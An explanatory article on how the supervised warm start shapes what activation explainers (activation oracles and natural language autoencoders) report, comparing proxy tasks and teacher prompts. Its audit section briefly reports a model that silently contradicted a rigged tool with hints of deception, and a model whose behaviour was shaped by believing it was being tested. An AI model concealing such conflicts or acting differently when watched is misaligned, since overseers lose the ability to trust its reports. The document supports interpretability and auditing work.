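# How warm-start supervision biases what learned activation explainers report

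## Activation explainers and why their training starts with supervised examples

Activation explainers are language models that take another language model's activations, its internal numbers, as input and describe in plain text what they encode. Researchers build them to look for things that a model represents but leaves out of its answers, such as a guess about who the user is or a suspicion that the conversation is a test. Most explainers start training by imitating examples that pair an activation with text the researchers chose or had another model write. This supervised stage is called the warm start. The explainer gets its initial vocabulary and habits from these examples, so readers of a finished explainer's report have to ask how much of it comes from the activation and how much from the examples.

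### What an activation is, and why nobody has the answer key

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer computes an update from the lists at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the current list. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is its state at one layer and one token position. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which presents one framework for explaining several models' activations, each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

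Every layer can bring in information from earlier positions, so the activation at a token usually holds information about much more than that token. It can also hold information that appears nowhere in the text so far. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found signs of "rabbit", the rhyme word it was going to use.

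A French-to-English translator can be trained on French sentences paired with their English versions. Activations don't come paired with explanations, because no one assigned meanings to the 4,096 numbers, which came out of training. The target model (the model whose activations are under study) can't be relied on to supply explanations either, since it may be unable to report its internal state or may misreport it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, points out that without knowing what an activation encodes, one cannot directly check whether an explanation of it is accurate.

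Researchers have the text that the target model was processing, and from it they can infer facts that the activation probably carries, such as the language, the topic or the next word. But the activation may have dropped most of what the text contains, and it may hold results that the model computed and the text never mentions. Every supervised example therefore pairs an activation with a label that someone believes fits it. Training on these pairs is a proxy task because it replaces the task researchers would prefer, copying true explanations, which they don't have.

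### Activation oracles

One kind of explainer answers questions. Pan and colleagues introduced the task in 2024 under the name LatentQA, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do it for arbitrary questions. The prompt to such an oracle has three parts: the number of the layer that the activations come from, one placeholder token for each activation (in practice a question mark), and a question in ordinary language, for example whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each activation to the residual stream at its placeholder, having first scaled it to the size of what is already there:

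$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $v_i$ is the activation from the target model, and $h_i$ is the oracle's own state at that position. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to $h_i$ because replacing $h_i$ made the activations grow too large during training.

The training data contained about a million examples, which mixed questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification and the prediction of neighbouring tokens. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor. The resulting oracles can do tasks that were not in their training data. In one test, the target models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes a variant in which a small trained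 adapter converts one activation into 64 token-like vectors. Its explainer was trained on 200,000 to 951,000 question-answer pairs, and did better with more of them.

Activation oracles are usually trained only on supervised examples, so no later stage tests what they learned against the activation. The question can also supply the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether the target model represents the user as Russian could guess something plausible from the wording alone.

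### Natural language autoencoders

The other main kind of explainer, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), takes no question as input. It consists of two language models trained together: a verbalizer that turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried information about the original. In the design of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one pass works as follows.

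1. The target model processes some text. The software takes the activation $h$ at one token from a middle-to-late layer $l$ and rescales it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt asks for an explanation of a vector and contains one special token. In place of that token's embedding the software inserts the activation, multiplied by a fixed constant.
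3. The verbalizer writes a description $z$, of under 500 tokens.
4. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after layer $l$. It receives the description inside a fixed prompt and nothing else. The software takes the layer-$l$ vector at the prompt's last token and applies a learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant vector). The result is the reconstruction $\hat{h}$.

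Training tries to make the squared distance between the two vectors small, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\right]$$

A raw error of this sort is hard to judge, since some sets of activations vary more than others. The usual score is therefore the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which divides the error by what one would get from always answering with the average activation $\bar{h}$:

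$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

Suppose there were only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with two numbers instead of thousands. Their average is (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the denominator is 0.5.

| Reconstruction of (1, 0) | Reconstruction of (0, 1) | Average squared error | FVE |
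|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Reconstructions worse than the average activation would give a negative score. FVE measures distance between vectors, so an FVE of 0.64 does not mean that 64% of the statements in the descriptions are true. A description can contain a false sentence that has little effect on the reconstruction.

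The reconstructor learns from this error by ordinary regression, predicting a known vector from text. The verbalizer outputs text, which can't be adjusted in small continuous steps, so it learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training shifts it toward those with smaller reconstruction error. This stage, called reconstruction training, doesn't require a person or model to say what a good explanation is, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the method unsupervised. That label doesn't fit the stage before it, which uses supervised examples.

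### Why reconstruction training needs a warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable when it began with two plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer in particular wrote nonsense. They attribute this to the fact that a language model has processed layer-$l$ activations only at layer $l$, never at the input, where it normally receives token embeddings. Reinforcement learning can only select among descriptions that the verbalizer already produces, so it has little to select from if all of them are nonsense.

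A second problem was that some early runs without a warm start degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up. The loss allows this because it rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector, so two networks that train together can settle on a code that means nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critical analysis of the method, attributes the descriptions' fluent English to the warm start and the KL penalty (a cost for drifting away from the warm-started verbalizer). It argues that the reconstruction objective contributes nothing to this fluency.

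That reading of the objective seems right. An NLA's output is legible because of the supervised examples, which researchers wrote by hand or had a model write.

For the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut text snippets at random points and recorded the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5, the teacher model, then summarized the text up to that point, without access to the activation. Its instructions were to describe what a language model would be using to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Because both halves learned from the same summaries, they start the next stage with shared conventions about what a description looks like.

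Imitation alone typically brings FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. After reconstruction training, the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reconstruction training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors, so a little over half of the final score was there before this training began. The rest comes slowly because each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to FVE.

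Other groups have kept the two-stage training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, with a supervised warm start for both halves followed by 500 rounds of reconstruction training. Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design and also used a supervised warm start and a KL penalty.

### Use in audits of frontier models

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the auditors to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in their original language. In another case, the auditors gave the model an arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 when the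 answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool returned its result, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this.

Interpretability tools have since become a regular part of such audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator equipped with these tools reviewed every transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2's automated behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that an internal belief about being tested had shaped something the model did. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly, because newer models do more of their reasoning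 without writing it down and reading their outputs may therefore catch fewer problems. Anthropic's researchers read NLA descriptions for recurring themes, give less weight to individual claims, and look for independent confirmation before they fully trust a finding.

### Content, framing and omission

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their summaries inevitably introduce "unknown biases" into the descriptions, and that they did not study these biases carefully. "Bias" here covers several different faults, and a test that detects one can miss another. The rigged calculator is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

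A report's content is what it claims. At the token where the model gave its answer, the NLA's descriptions referred to deception and to an awareness of something incorrect. Suppose the warm-start texts had mentioned deception whenever a reply departed from a tool's output. An explainer trained on them could have learned to report deception for any activation from such a reply, whether or not the target model represented deception.

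A report's framing is the terms and format it uses to state a claim. "The model registers a discrepancy" and "the model plans to deceive" might both be attempts to describe the same activation, but they would lead an auditor to very different conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the milder reading because the references to deception appeared only at the answer and not in the tokens before it. The warm start certainly affected the format. The teacher's summaries were short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the NLAs still used that format at the end of reconstruction training.

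An explainer may omit the kinds of information that its warm-start examples never mentioned. If no text in the warm start had mentioned an intermediate result, the explainer might not have learned to report one, and the early 491 could have been present in the activation without appearing in any description. An omission is harder to notice than a false claim because there is no sentence to check. An auditor can treat a report that doesn't mention deception as evidence against deception only if the explainer would have mentioned it had it been there.

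## Choosing the proxy task

Researchers have mostly used four tasks to give an explainer something to imitate in the warm start: summarizing the text before the activation, predicting the tokens near it, answering questions about a conversation, and answering yes-or-no questions about a text. Researchers can get labels for all four without understanding the activation. But each task rewards a particular way of writing, and the explainer may keep writing that way when an auditor later uses it for something else.

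### A training pair from each task

In the table below, the summary and the LatentQA question come from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and the yes-or-no question comes from Karvonen and colleagues. The token-prediction row uses the same passage as the summary, so the two labels are easy to compare.

| Task | Source of the activation | Question | Text the explainer learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
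| Summary | A passage on Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos" | None | Five short paragraphs on the unfinished title, the course of events, the style and the likely continuation |
| Token prediction | The same passage | Which tokens came before this? | "is described in detail in the Annals of the" |
| LatentQA | A chat in which the user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics | "In what ways does the assistant engage the user through its responses?" | By presenting paradoxes about quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry" |
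| Yes/no | "The city of Paris is in Italy." | Is this statement true? | No |

A verbalizer that imitates summaries learns to describe a text's genre and style and to predict how it continues. Because the teacher model never sees the activation, a summary can mention things that the activation has lost, and training then rewards the verbalizer for guessing them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the two or three features most useful for predicting the next token at five positions in each of 100,000 web documents. After 500 rounds of reconstruction training, the sample descriptions still ended with a paragraph that began "Final token" and listed possible continuations. The next section covers how much of this comes from the wording of the teacher's prompt.

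One proxy task is token prediction. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call PastLens, the explainer receives one activation from ordinary text and has to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before it. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues also predict the tokens that come after. They compare the task to the pretraining of ordinary language models, because any collection of text supplies examples without any labeling. The target tokens are also always correct, in the sense that they really did appear next to the activation's position in the text. The task rewards the explainer for recovering the wording of a text.

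The LatentQA data of Pan and colleagues consist of synthetic conversations in which the assistant follows an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The instruction is usually in the system prompt, the text that sets an assistant's behaviour before the user writes anything. Because researchers know the instruction, they can have a language model write questions and answers about its effects. For example, a question about the assistant's tone might have the answer "Formal and professional". An explainer trained on these pairs learns to reply in fluent sentences and to accept whatever the question presupposes. In the quantum mechanics example, the first half of the answer depends on the topic of the chat, but the phrase about curiosity would fit almost any friendly conversation. The explainer can learn to produce such phrases without using any information from the activation.

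For the yes-or-no task, Karvonen and colleagues adapted seven existing datasets covering topics such as sentiment, verb tense and the truth of simple statements, and took 48,000 examples from each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 rewordings of each question template, and the researchers kept "Yes" and "No" answers roughly balanced. They also varied the activation's position among the last few tokens, because oracles trained on only one position generalized poorly. The task rewards definite, one-word answers. It contains no examples in which the right answer is that the activation doesn't determine the answer, and the researchers report that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

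### Text inversion

An oracle can get the Paris question right in two ways. It might detect from the activation that the target model represents the statement as false. Or it might recover the words "The city of Paris is in Italy" from the activation and then apply its own knowledge of geography, since the oracle is a language model too. In the second route, which interpretability researchers call text inversion, the oracle recovers only the surrounding text from the activation.

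Both routes give the same answer here, but text inversion is much less useful to an auditor, who already has the text. It gives the auditor a second model's opinion of that text, which the auditor may mistake for the target model's own. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes text inversion as the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language.

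The released oracles were trained heavily on recovering text. Of the roughly one million examples that Karvonen and colleagues used, 600,000 were token prediction, 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, and 64,000 were LatentQA questions. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, which tests the public oracles for Qwen3 models, attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion, which it traces to this training mix. In token prediction, the correct answer is the nearby text, so anything that helps the oracle recover the wording lowers its training loss. Detecting a belief or a plan helps only to the extent that the belief or plan changes which words appear. Recovering text also helps with the other tasks. In one yes-or-no example, the question is whether a sentence about protesters in London mentions London. An oracle that can already recover the sentence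 learns nothing more from this example.

Karvonen and colleagues took two precautions that make inversion harder. First, the tokens to be predicted never overlap with the tokens whose activations the oracle receives, so it has to use the information an activation carries about other positions. Second, two-thirds of the yes-or-no examples supply a single activation, because the oracle could answer many of these questions by inversion if it received activations from the whole text. Even with these precautions, the correct answer in most of the training is a stretch of text.

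Token prediction seems to teach a general ability to get information out of activations, as well as a preference for one kind of information. In one experiment on Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues compared two training mixes of 400,000 examples each. One consisted of LatentQA and yes-or-no questions, and in the other 60% of the examples were token prediction. The second mix did better on most measures, although it contained far fewer questions. Adding token prediction also greatly improved results on tests whose answer appears nowhere in the input, such as the secret-word test. Recovering the input text can't produce the secret word by itself, although recovered hints might help an oracle guess it.

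Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, explicitly use text inversion. Their explainer reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text, without access to the activation or the original text. They argue that when an ordinary oracle gives a wrong answer, nobody can tell whether it failed to read the information or lost it while composing the answer. With an intermediate text, a person can check whether the information appears there. If a detail is missing, the activation may still have contained it and the explainer may have failed to recover it.

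After supervised training alone, this explainer scored 0.458 on questions about texts that Llama-3.1-8B had processed. An oracle trained on LatentQA-style questions scored 0.475, and the explainer from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, which learns to reconstruct source text before it learns to answer questions, scored 0.492. Zhao and colleagues then trained their explainer with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of the model's own outputs, one ranked above the other. After four rounds, it scored 0.608.

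Some of that gain needs discounting because the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied both the final scores and most of the training reward, and because the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. More importantly for choosing a proxy task, all the questions were about the source text. The scores therefore show that the explainer recovers texts well, but not whether it would report a belief that the text doesn't mention.

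### An explainer that ignored the question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the clearest case of models continuing a proxy task after the training that was supposed to replace it. They trained copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on between 16,000 and 3,000,000 PastLens sequences, then fine-tuned each copy in the same way on LatentQA questions. On an evaluation called CoT Hints, the copies trained on two and three million sequences ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding tokens, apparently because the fine-tuning had not overridden the habit they learned from PastLens.

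This happened on one evaluation and only after very large amounts of token prediction. The researchers describe the fine-tuning that followed, on a single narrow dataset, as minimal. On the other evaluations, the PastLens copies were often about as good as oracles that started from an NLA's verbalizer, and they took fewer resources to train. The result shows that the effects of a proxy task can survive later supervision if there is enough proxy training, but it doesn't establish how much is enough for other models or mixtures.

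An auditor would notice a failure like this immediately, because a fragment of the input doesn't look like an answer. A milder form would be harder to catch. If the oracle recovered the preceding text and paraphrased it in reply to the question, the output would look like a reading of the activation.

The order of training probably matters as well. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on a mixture of token prediction and questions, so the oracles had to tell the tasks apart from the start. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried training on the tasks one after another and found that the oracle forgot tasks that were missing from the current stage. They recommend taking at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks. They also tried one pass with 90% token prediction and 10% conversational questions, followed by a pass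 with the proportions reversed, and saw no meaningful improvement. Training in separate stages can make an oracle retain too much of an early task or too little, so a mixture is the safer default.

### Better questions

Bauer and colleagues give three reasons to think that training on LatentQA gives oracles bad habits. First, its questions often ask for details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not hold, so the oracle has to guess. Second, the questions are about the prompt rather than the target model's own reasoning. Third, an older model, OpenAI's o1, wrote them. An oracle that often can't find the answer does best by writing something vague or plausible, so the first problem could explain the common complaints that oracles are vague and that they make things up.

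Their replacement starts from the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits this reasoning into a beginning and a continuation, then writes a question about the continuation. The oracle receives activations only from the beginning. Sonnet is instructed to write a question that would be hard to answer from the text of the beginning but could plausibly be answered from its activations. For example, if the reasoning sets out two methods for a problem and then pursues one, the question might ask which method the model is about to use.

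The label is now an answer based on what the target model went on to write, rather than a summary based on what a teacher thinks a model would be attending to. This still involves some guesswork, because Sonnet judges whether the activations could already contain the answer. If the target model hadn't yet chosen a method at the split, the pair trains the oracle to guess.

To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven evaluations that try to make text inversion unprofitable. One of them supplies activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. The overall score is adjusted for chance, so that guessing earns no credit. They retrained the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues on 50 million tokens and changed one thing at a time, with three random seeds for each version:

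| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.244 |
| Token prediction moved from web text to the target model's own reasoning | 0.274 |
| LatentQA replaced by the new questions | 0.310 |
| All changes together, including activations from several layers and a stronger injection | 0.435 |

Replacing the LatentQA questions gave the largest single improvement, even though they made up only about 6% of the original examples. The smaller change was to replace web pages with text the target model wrote itself. One can often predict the next words of a web page from the previous ones, without knowing much about what the target model is computing. When the model wrote the text, its activations should contain more information about what follows. Bauer and colleagues expected this change to help and describe its effect as modest.

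The dataset swap changed the design of the questions, the text they draw on and the model that wrote them all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. Several AObench tasks also concern reasoning in progress, such as whether the model is about to backtrack, so the new data resemble the test more closely than LatentQA does. Bauer and colleagues add that the model judges are noisy on open-ended answers and that the reasoning data they collected contained too much mathematics.

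The full recipe made answers less vague, scoring 0.205 against the original's 0.076 on a chance-adjusted measure of how specific and falsifiable they are. The new questions and the extra layers contributed most of the gain. Hallucination at first got worse when the new questions were added. Bauer and colleagues think this is because the oracle began making more specific claims, which can be wrong in ways that a judge notices. Apart from that first step, the hallucination score, where higher means fewer hallucinations, improved steadily from 68.8% to 84.6%. The last few points came from injecting the activation more strongly, which is unrelated to the choice of questions.

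A low rate of false claims is therefore weak evidence that a proxy task is a good choice when vagueness has not also been measured, because vague descriptions from an oracle, such as that the model is "considering the problem", will rarely be wrong.

### Token prediction followed by reconstruction training

Chalnev's cycle-consistent oracle is an example of reconstruction training after a warm start of this kind. The design resembles an NLA. The verbalizer and reconstructor are both versions of Qwen3-8B, and the activations come from its middle layer. The warm start used about 50,000 examples, a mixture of LatentQA questions and token prediction on English web text. Reconstruction training then ran for 4,000 steps, with four descriptions for each activation.

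The resulting descriptions are mostly guesses at the surrounding text. In a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description at the word "She" has a girl named Sarah giving away marbles. It keeps the structure of the situation but changes the names and objects. These guesses still identify the activation well. When Chalnev reconstructed an activation from its description and compared it with 1,000 candidates, the nearest match was correct 95.7% of the time.

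Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations to detect one property. GPT-5 read each description and answered a yes-or-no question from it. With the activation at the last token, the results were:

| Property | Linear probe | Answer from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0% | 61.3% |
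| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or other tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The language result is no better than a coin toss, although the probe could find the answer in the activation almost every time. Chalnev suspected the English-only training data and trained another version with multilingual text, which reached 78.5%. So most of the failure came from the training data, but even with multilingual text the explainer missed about a fifth of what the probe could find. The descriptions came close to the probe on news topics and tense, where a rough guess at the text is enough to answer the question.

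Chalnev's explanation is that reconstruction training rewards copying. Because the reconstructor is a version of the target model, a copy of the original text puts it into a state much like the target model's. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, so an explainer can gain a great deal by quoting.

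NLAs first trained on summaries quote less than this incentive would suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that some descriptions contain sentences from the context, but that such sentences don't dominate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the longest run of tokens that a description shared with the source averaged 2.8 for a standard NLA and 11.2 for a variant that received activations from 12 consecutive positions.

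Chalnev conjectures that training reinforces whichever kind of output the verbalizer starts with, which would explain the difference. If the verbalizer starts out writing descriptions, the reconstructor learns to work from descriptions, and further training reinforces them. The same would happen if the verbalizer started out guessing the original text.

The conjecture is plausible and untested. Besides its warm start, Chalnev's oracle differs from the NLAs in using a middle layer, shorter descriptions, and a KL penalty that kept the output close to what the original Qwen3-8B would write with no activation to describe. That penalty might also favour ordinary prose over descriptions. A proper test would warm-start one explainer on summaries and another on token prediction, use the same activations and reconstruction stage for both, and then compare how much each quotes the text and how much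 information it reports that is not in the text.

### Matching the task to the use

Summaries are the best-supported choice for open-ended audits, where nobody yet knows what to ask. The explainer needs no question, so it gets no hints from one, and its output is already readable. The drawback is that every example reflects what a teacher model treats as important. If Chalnev is right about early habits, summaries also give reconstruction training a better starting point than token prediction does.

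An oracle that has to answer an auditor's questions needs a mixture of training tasks. Token prediction can easily supply most of it, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it improves performance on quite different tasks. But its training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. Bauer and colleagues found that the loss keeps falling predictably with more data, and they warn that the oracle may only be fitting surface patterns of the text. They saw most of the improvement on their evaluations within the first 10% of training, so a team can compare several mixtures in short runs before starting a full one. For the conversational part, there is better evidence for questions about what the target model did next than for LatentQA. Bauer and colleagues expect NLA training to replace token prediction as the first stage eventually, but in the comparison by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, PastLens was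 often just as good and took less compute.

Yes-or-no training suits a property that someone can name in advance and label in thousands of examples. A linear probe works under the same conditions, takes far less compute, and can't produce a false explanation. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles narrowly on such tasks, and the oracles consistently matched probes but never clearly beat them. Yes-or-no examples are more useful as part of a larger mixture than as the whole warm start.

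Reconstructing the source text is a reasonable task for finding out what an activation has kept, such as whether a name from the start of a paragraph is still available at its end. No other task lets the auditor check the output against the original word by word. But training only on reconstruction never rewards an explainer for mentioning anything that the text leaves out.

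## Choosing the teacher model and writing its prompt

An activation oracle's answers shift with the wording of the auditor's question. An NLA takes no question, but its explanations are affected by the wording of the prompt that researchers gave the teacher model before training began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues include their prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 in an appendix. The verbalizer is never given this prompt, but it trains on the texts Claude wrote in response and learns Claude's writing habits along with the content.

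### What the prompt asks for

The researchers tell Claude that a language model must predict what comes after a snippet of text. They ask Claude to identify the four or five features that the model would rely on most, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about" where the snippet ends. Claude should list the most important feature first and describe each in about 5 to 15 words. It may hedge with words such as "often" where the model would be uncertain, and it may quote from the text.

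The prompt then offers ten types of feature as inspiration, each with an invented example. The types cover syntax, meaning, style, the momentum of a story or argument, logical dependencies, genre, dialogue, repetition, words that usually follow one another, and how certain the text sounds. Six of the examples state what must come next or usually does. In one, a list is introduced as having three items and only two have appeared, so the third is "now required".

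All ten types are properties of a text or its continuation. None covers a belief about the user, a goal, or a result that the model has worked out but not written down. Claude may still mention such things, since the list is only a suggestion, but the list includes no examples of them. If a finished NLA reports a hidden goal, the idea is therefore unlikely to have come from this list. The verbalizer also gets little practice writing about goals.

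The last feature must describe the very end of the snippet, including its role and how it relates to what came before. This can conflict with putting the most important feature first, because the end of a text often matters most for the next token. In the one published example, Claude covers the same unfinished title in both the first and last paragraphs. The order of paragraphs in an NLA's description is therefore a poor guide to what mattered most to the target model.

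### Traces of the prompt in finished descriptions

*Some observations about NLA explanations* examines descriptions that the public NLA for Gemma-3-12B wrote for 40,000 tokens, half from ordinary documents and half from chats. Almost all the descriptions that its author read have the same three parts: a sentence on the document's type and topic, a quotation from the surrounding text with a comment, and a sentence about the current token. The table compares some of their wording with the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's description of the carrot couplet.

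| What the prompt encourages | Opus 4.6 NLA | Gemma-3-12B NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the genre | "Recognizable joke template" | "Literary narrative pattern" |
| Stating what should follow | "sets up completion like" | "requiring a noun phrase" |
| Hedging | "likely humorous reveal" | "likely 'elements' or 'aspects'" |
| Quoting the text | "He quickly grabbed the carrot" | "The focus is on the raw energy and" |
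| Ending with the last token | A paragraph that begins "Final token" | A sentence that begins "Final token" |

Anyone who describes a text might write "likely" or "pattern", so the number of paragraphs is better evidence than the vocabulary. The researchers asked the teacher for two or three features for the open models, instead of four or five. Gemma's descriptions have three paragraphs, while the one for the couplet has five.

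The verbalizer's own prompt may also affect the number, since the Claude version specifies four or five snippets. But it contains nothing about starting with the genre or ending with the last token. That order almost certainly comes from the summaries. It survived reconstruction training, with help from the KL penalty, and so did the summaries' short paragraphs with topic headings.

Some habits are harder to trace. In the Gemma data, 80% of the descriptions of chat tokens begin with the word "Structured", compared with 7% of the others. The word may be accurate, since chatbots often write in headings and lists. It could also have become a stock opening because of the prompt, which includes "Syntactic/structural constraints" among its ten feature types, or because of the open models' reconstruction training, in which chats had half the weight.

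Other work already relies on this layout. In a post on the blog of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, Lin and Chanin (2026) report that the public NLAs "happened to" write three paragraphs, the last about the token itself. They use this to score labels that other methods have given to a model's internal features. Comparing a label with only the last paragraph of the NLA's description worked slightly better than using the whole description. They call the method "extremely hacky" because other NLAs may be structured differently. They are right to be cautious, since the structure depends on a few lines in the teacher's prompt.

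Researchers can choose quite different categories. *NLA warmstart data (Qwen3-8B, layer 24)* is a public dataset with two sets of warm-start texts. Each text in the first set has eight free-form bullet points. The reconstructor turns each bullet point into a vector, and the eight vectors must add up to the activation. Texts in the second set cover four fixed topics: where the text comes from, the persona, information about the user, and the model's goal. A verbalizer trained on the second set would probably name a goal for every activation, even when the target model represents nothing worth calling a goal. The dataset comes without results, so we don't know how often this happens.

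### From Claude's summary to the trained NLA

The published example is the passage on Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". The king's men have arrested a group of officials, a war minister pleads for the ministers to be consulted before anyone is killed, and the passage turns to the cabinet meeting on the next day. Claude's five paragraphs make these points:

1. The title needs the name of the dynasty, as in earlier mentions.
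2. The narrative has moved from the arrests to the following day and should continue in sequence.
3. The style is that of a formal historical chronicle.
4. Earlier section headings are quotations, so the account of the meeting will probably include dialogue.
5. The sentence is a fragment, and the unfinished name has to be completed before anything else can begin.

Claude did not follow the instructions closely. Its paragraphs are 20 to 37 words long, over the suggested 5 to 15, and it calls the name "truncated" although it was told it didn't need to mention that the text is cut off. Anyone who trains an explainer should therefore read a sample of the teacher's texts as well as the prompt.

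Claude got all five points by reading the passage. Yet the last paragraph says the fragment "creates immediate syntactic requirement", which sounds like a report of something happening inside a model. A verbalizer trained on many such sentences will learn to write this way, and an auditor can't tell from the phrasing alone whether a statement reflects the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran the trained Opus 4.6 NLA on a text about Korean historical records and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check its claims. The text was probably different from Claude's passage, because Claude's passage names the Annals in English and Haiku found no mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, their Korean title. The claims they quote are also Haiku's rewordings, so the format in the comparison below comes from the couplet.

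| | Claude's summary | Trained NLA | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Five short paragraphs, the last on the end of the text | Five short paragraphs, the last on the final token | Close |
| Type of claim | Genre, style, quotations, likely continuation | Genre, style, quotations, likely continuation | Close |
| Content: theme | Court politics in Joseon Korea | Historical records of the Joseon dynasty | Related, though the passages probably differ |
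| Content: details | A dated event and quotations, taken from the passage | A figure named Jungjong, and a mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* that is not in the text | Same kind of detail, but not reliable |

The verbalizer used the same format and types of claim for a poem as for the unrelated Korean passage. The theme it reported changed with the text, as expected if it gets the theme from the activation.

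Quoting is the most troublesome habit the verbalizer learned from its teacher, Claude. Claude could copy from the passage, but the verbalizer has only a vector to work from. In the couplet, the man "saw a carrot and had to grab it", but the NLA's description puts quotation marks around a version in which he quickly grabs it and eats it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text supports an NLA's claims about themes more often than its claims about specific details, including alleged quotations. Reconstruction training may also encourage quoting, but a team that wants fewer invented quotations could start by removing the invitation to quote from the teacher's prompt.

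### "Leads the witness"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by having Claude imagine the internal processing of a model that reads the text, rather than asking for a literal summary. They did this because the verbalizer will eventually have to describe activations, and they wanted its first training examples to resemble that task. The choice also introduces unknown biases, which they acknowledge.

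In their introduction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list five limitations of NLAs: false claims, the inability to trace a statement to a part of the activation, the verbalizer's ability to add its own inferences, cost, and an objective that could in principle reward copying or unreadable text. They acknowledge biases from the warm start only in the appendix, next to the prompt. The limitation on false claims comes closest to covering these biases, because there they concede that general claims about the model's processing can be hard to check, and the prompt is designed to produce such claims.

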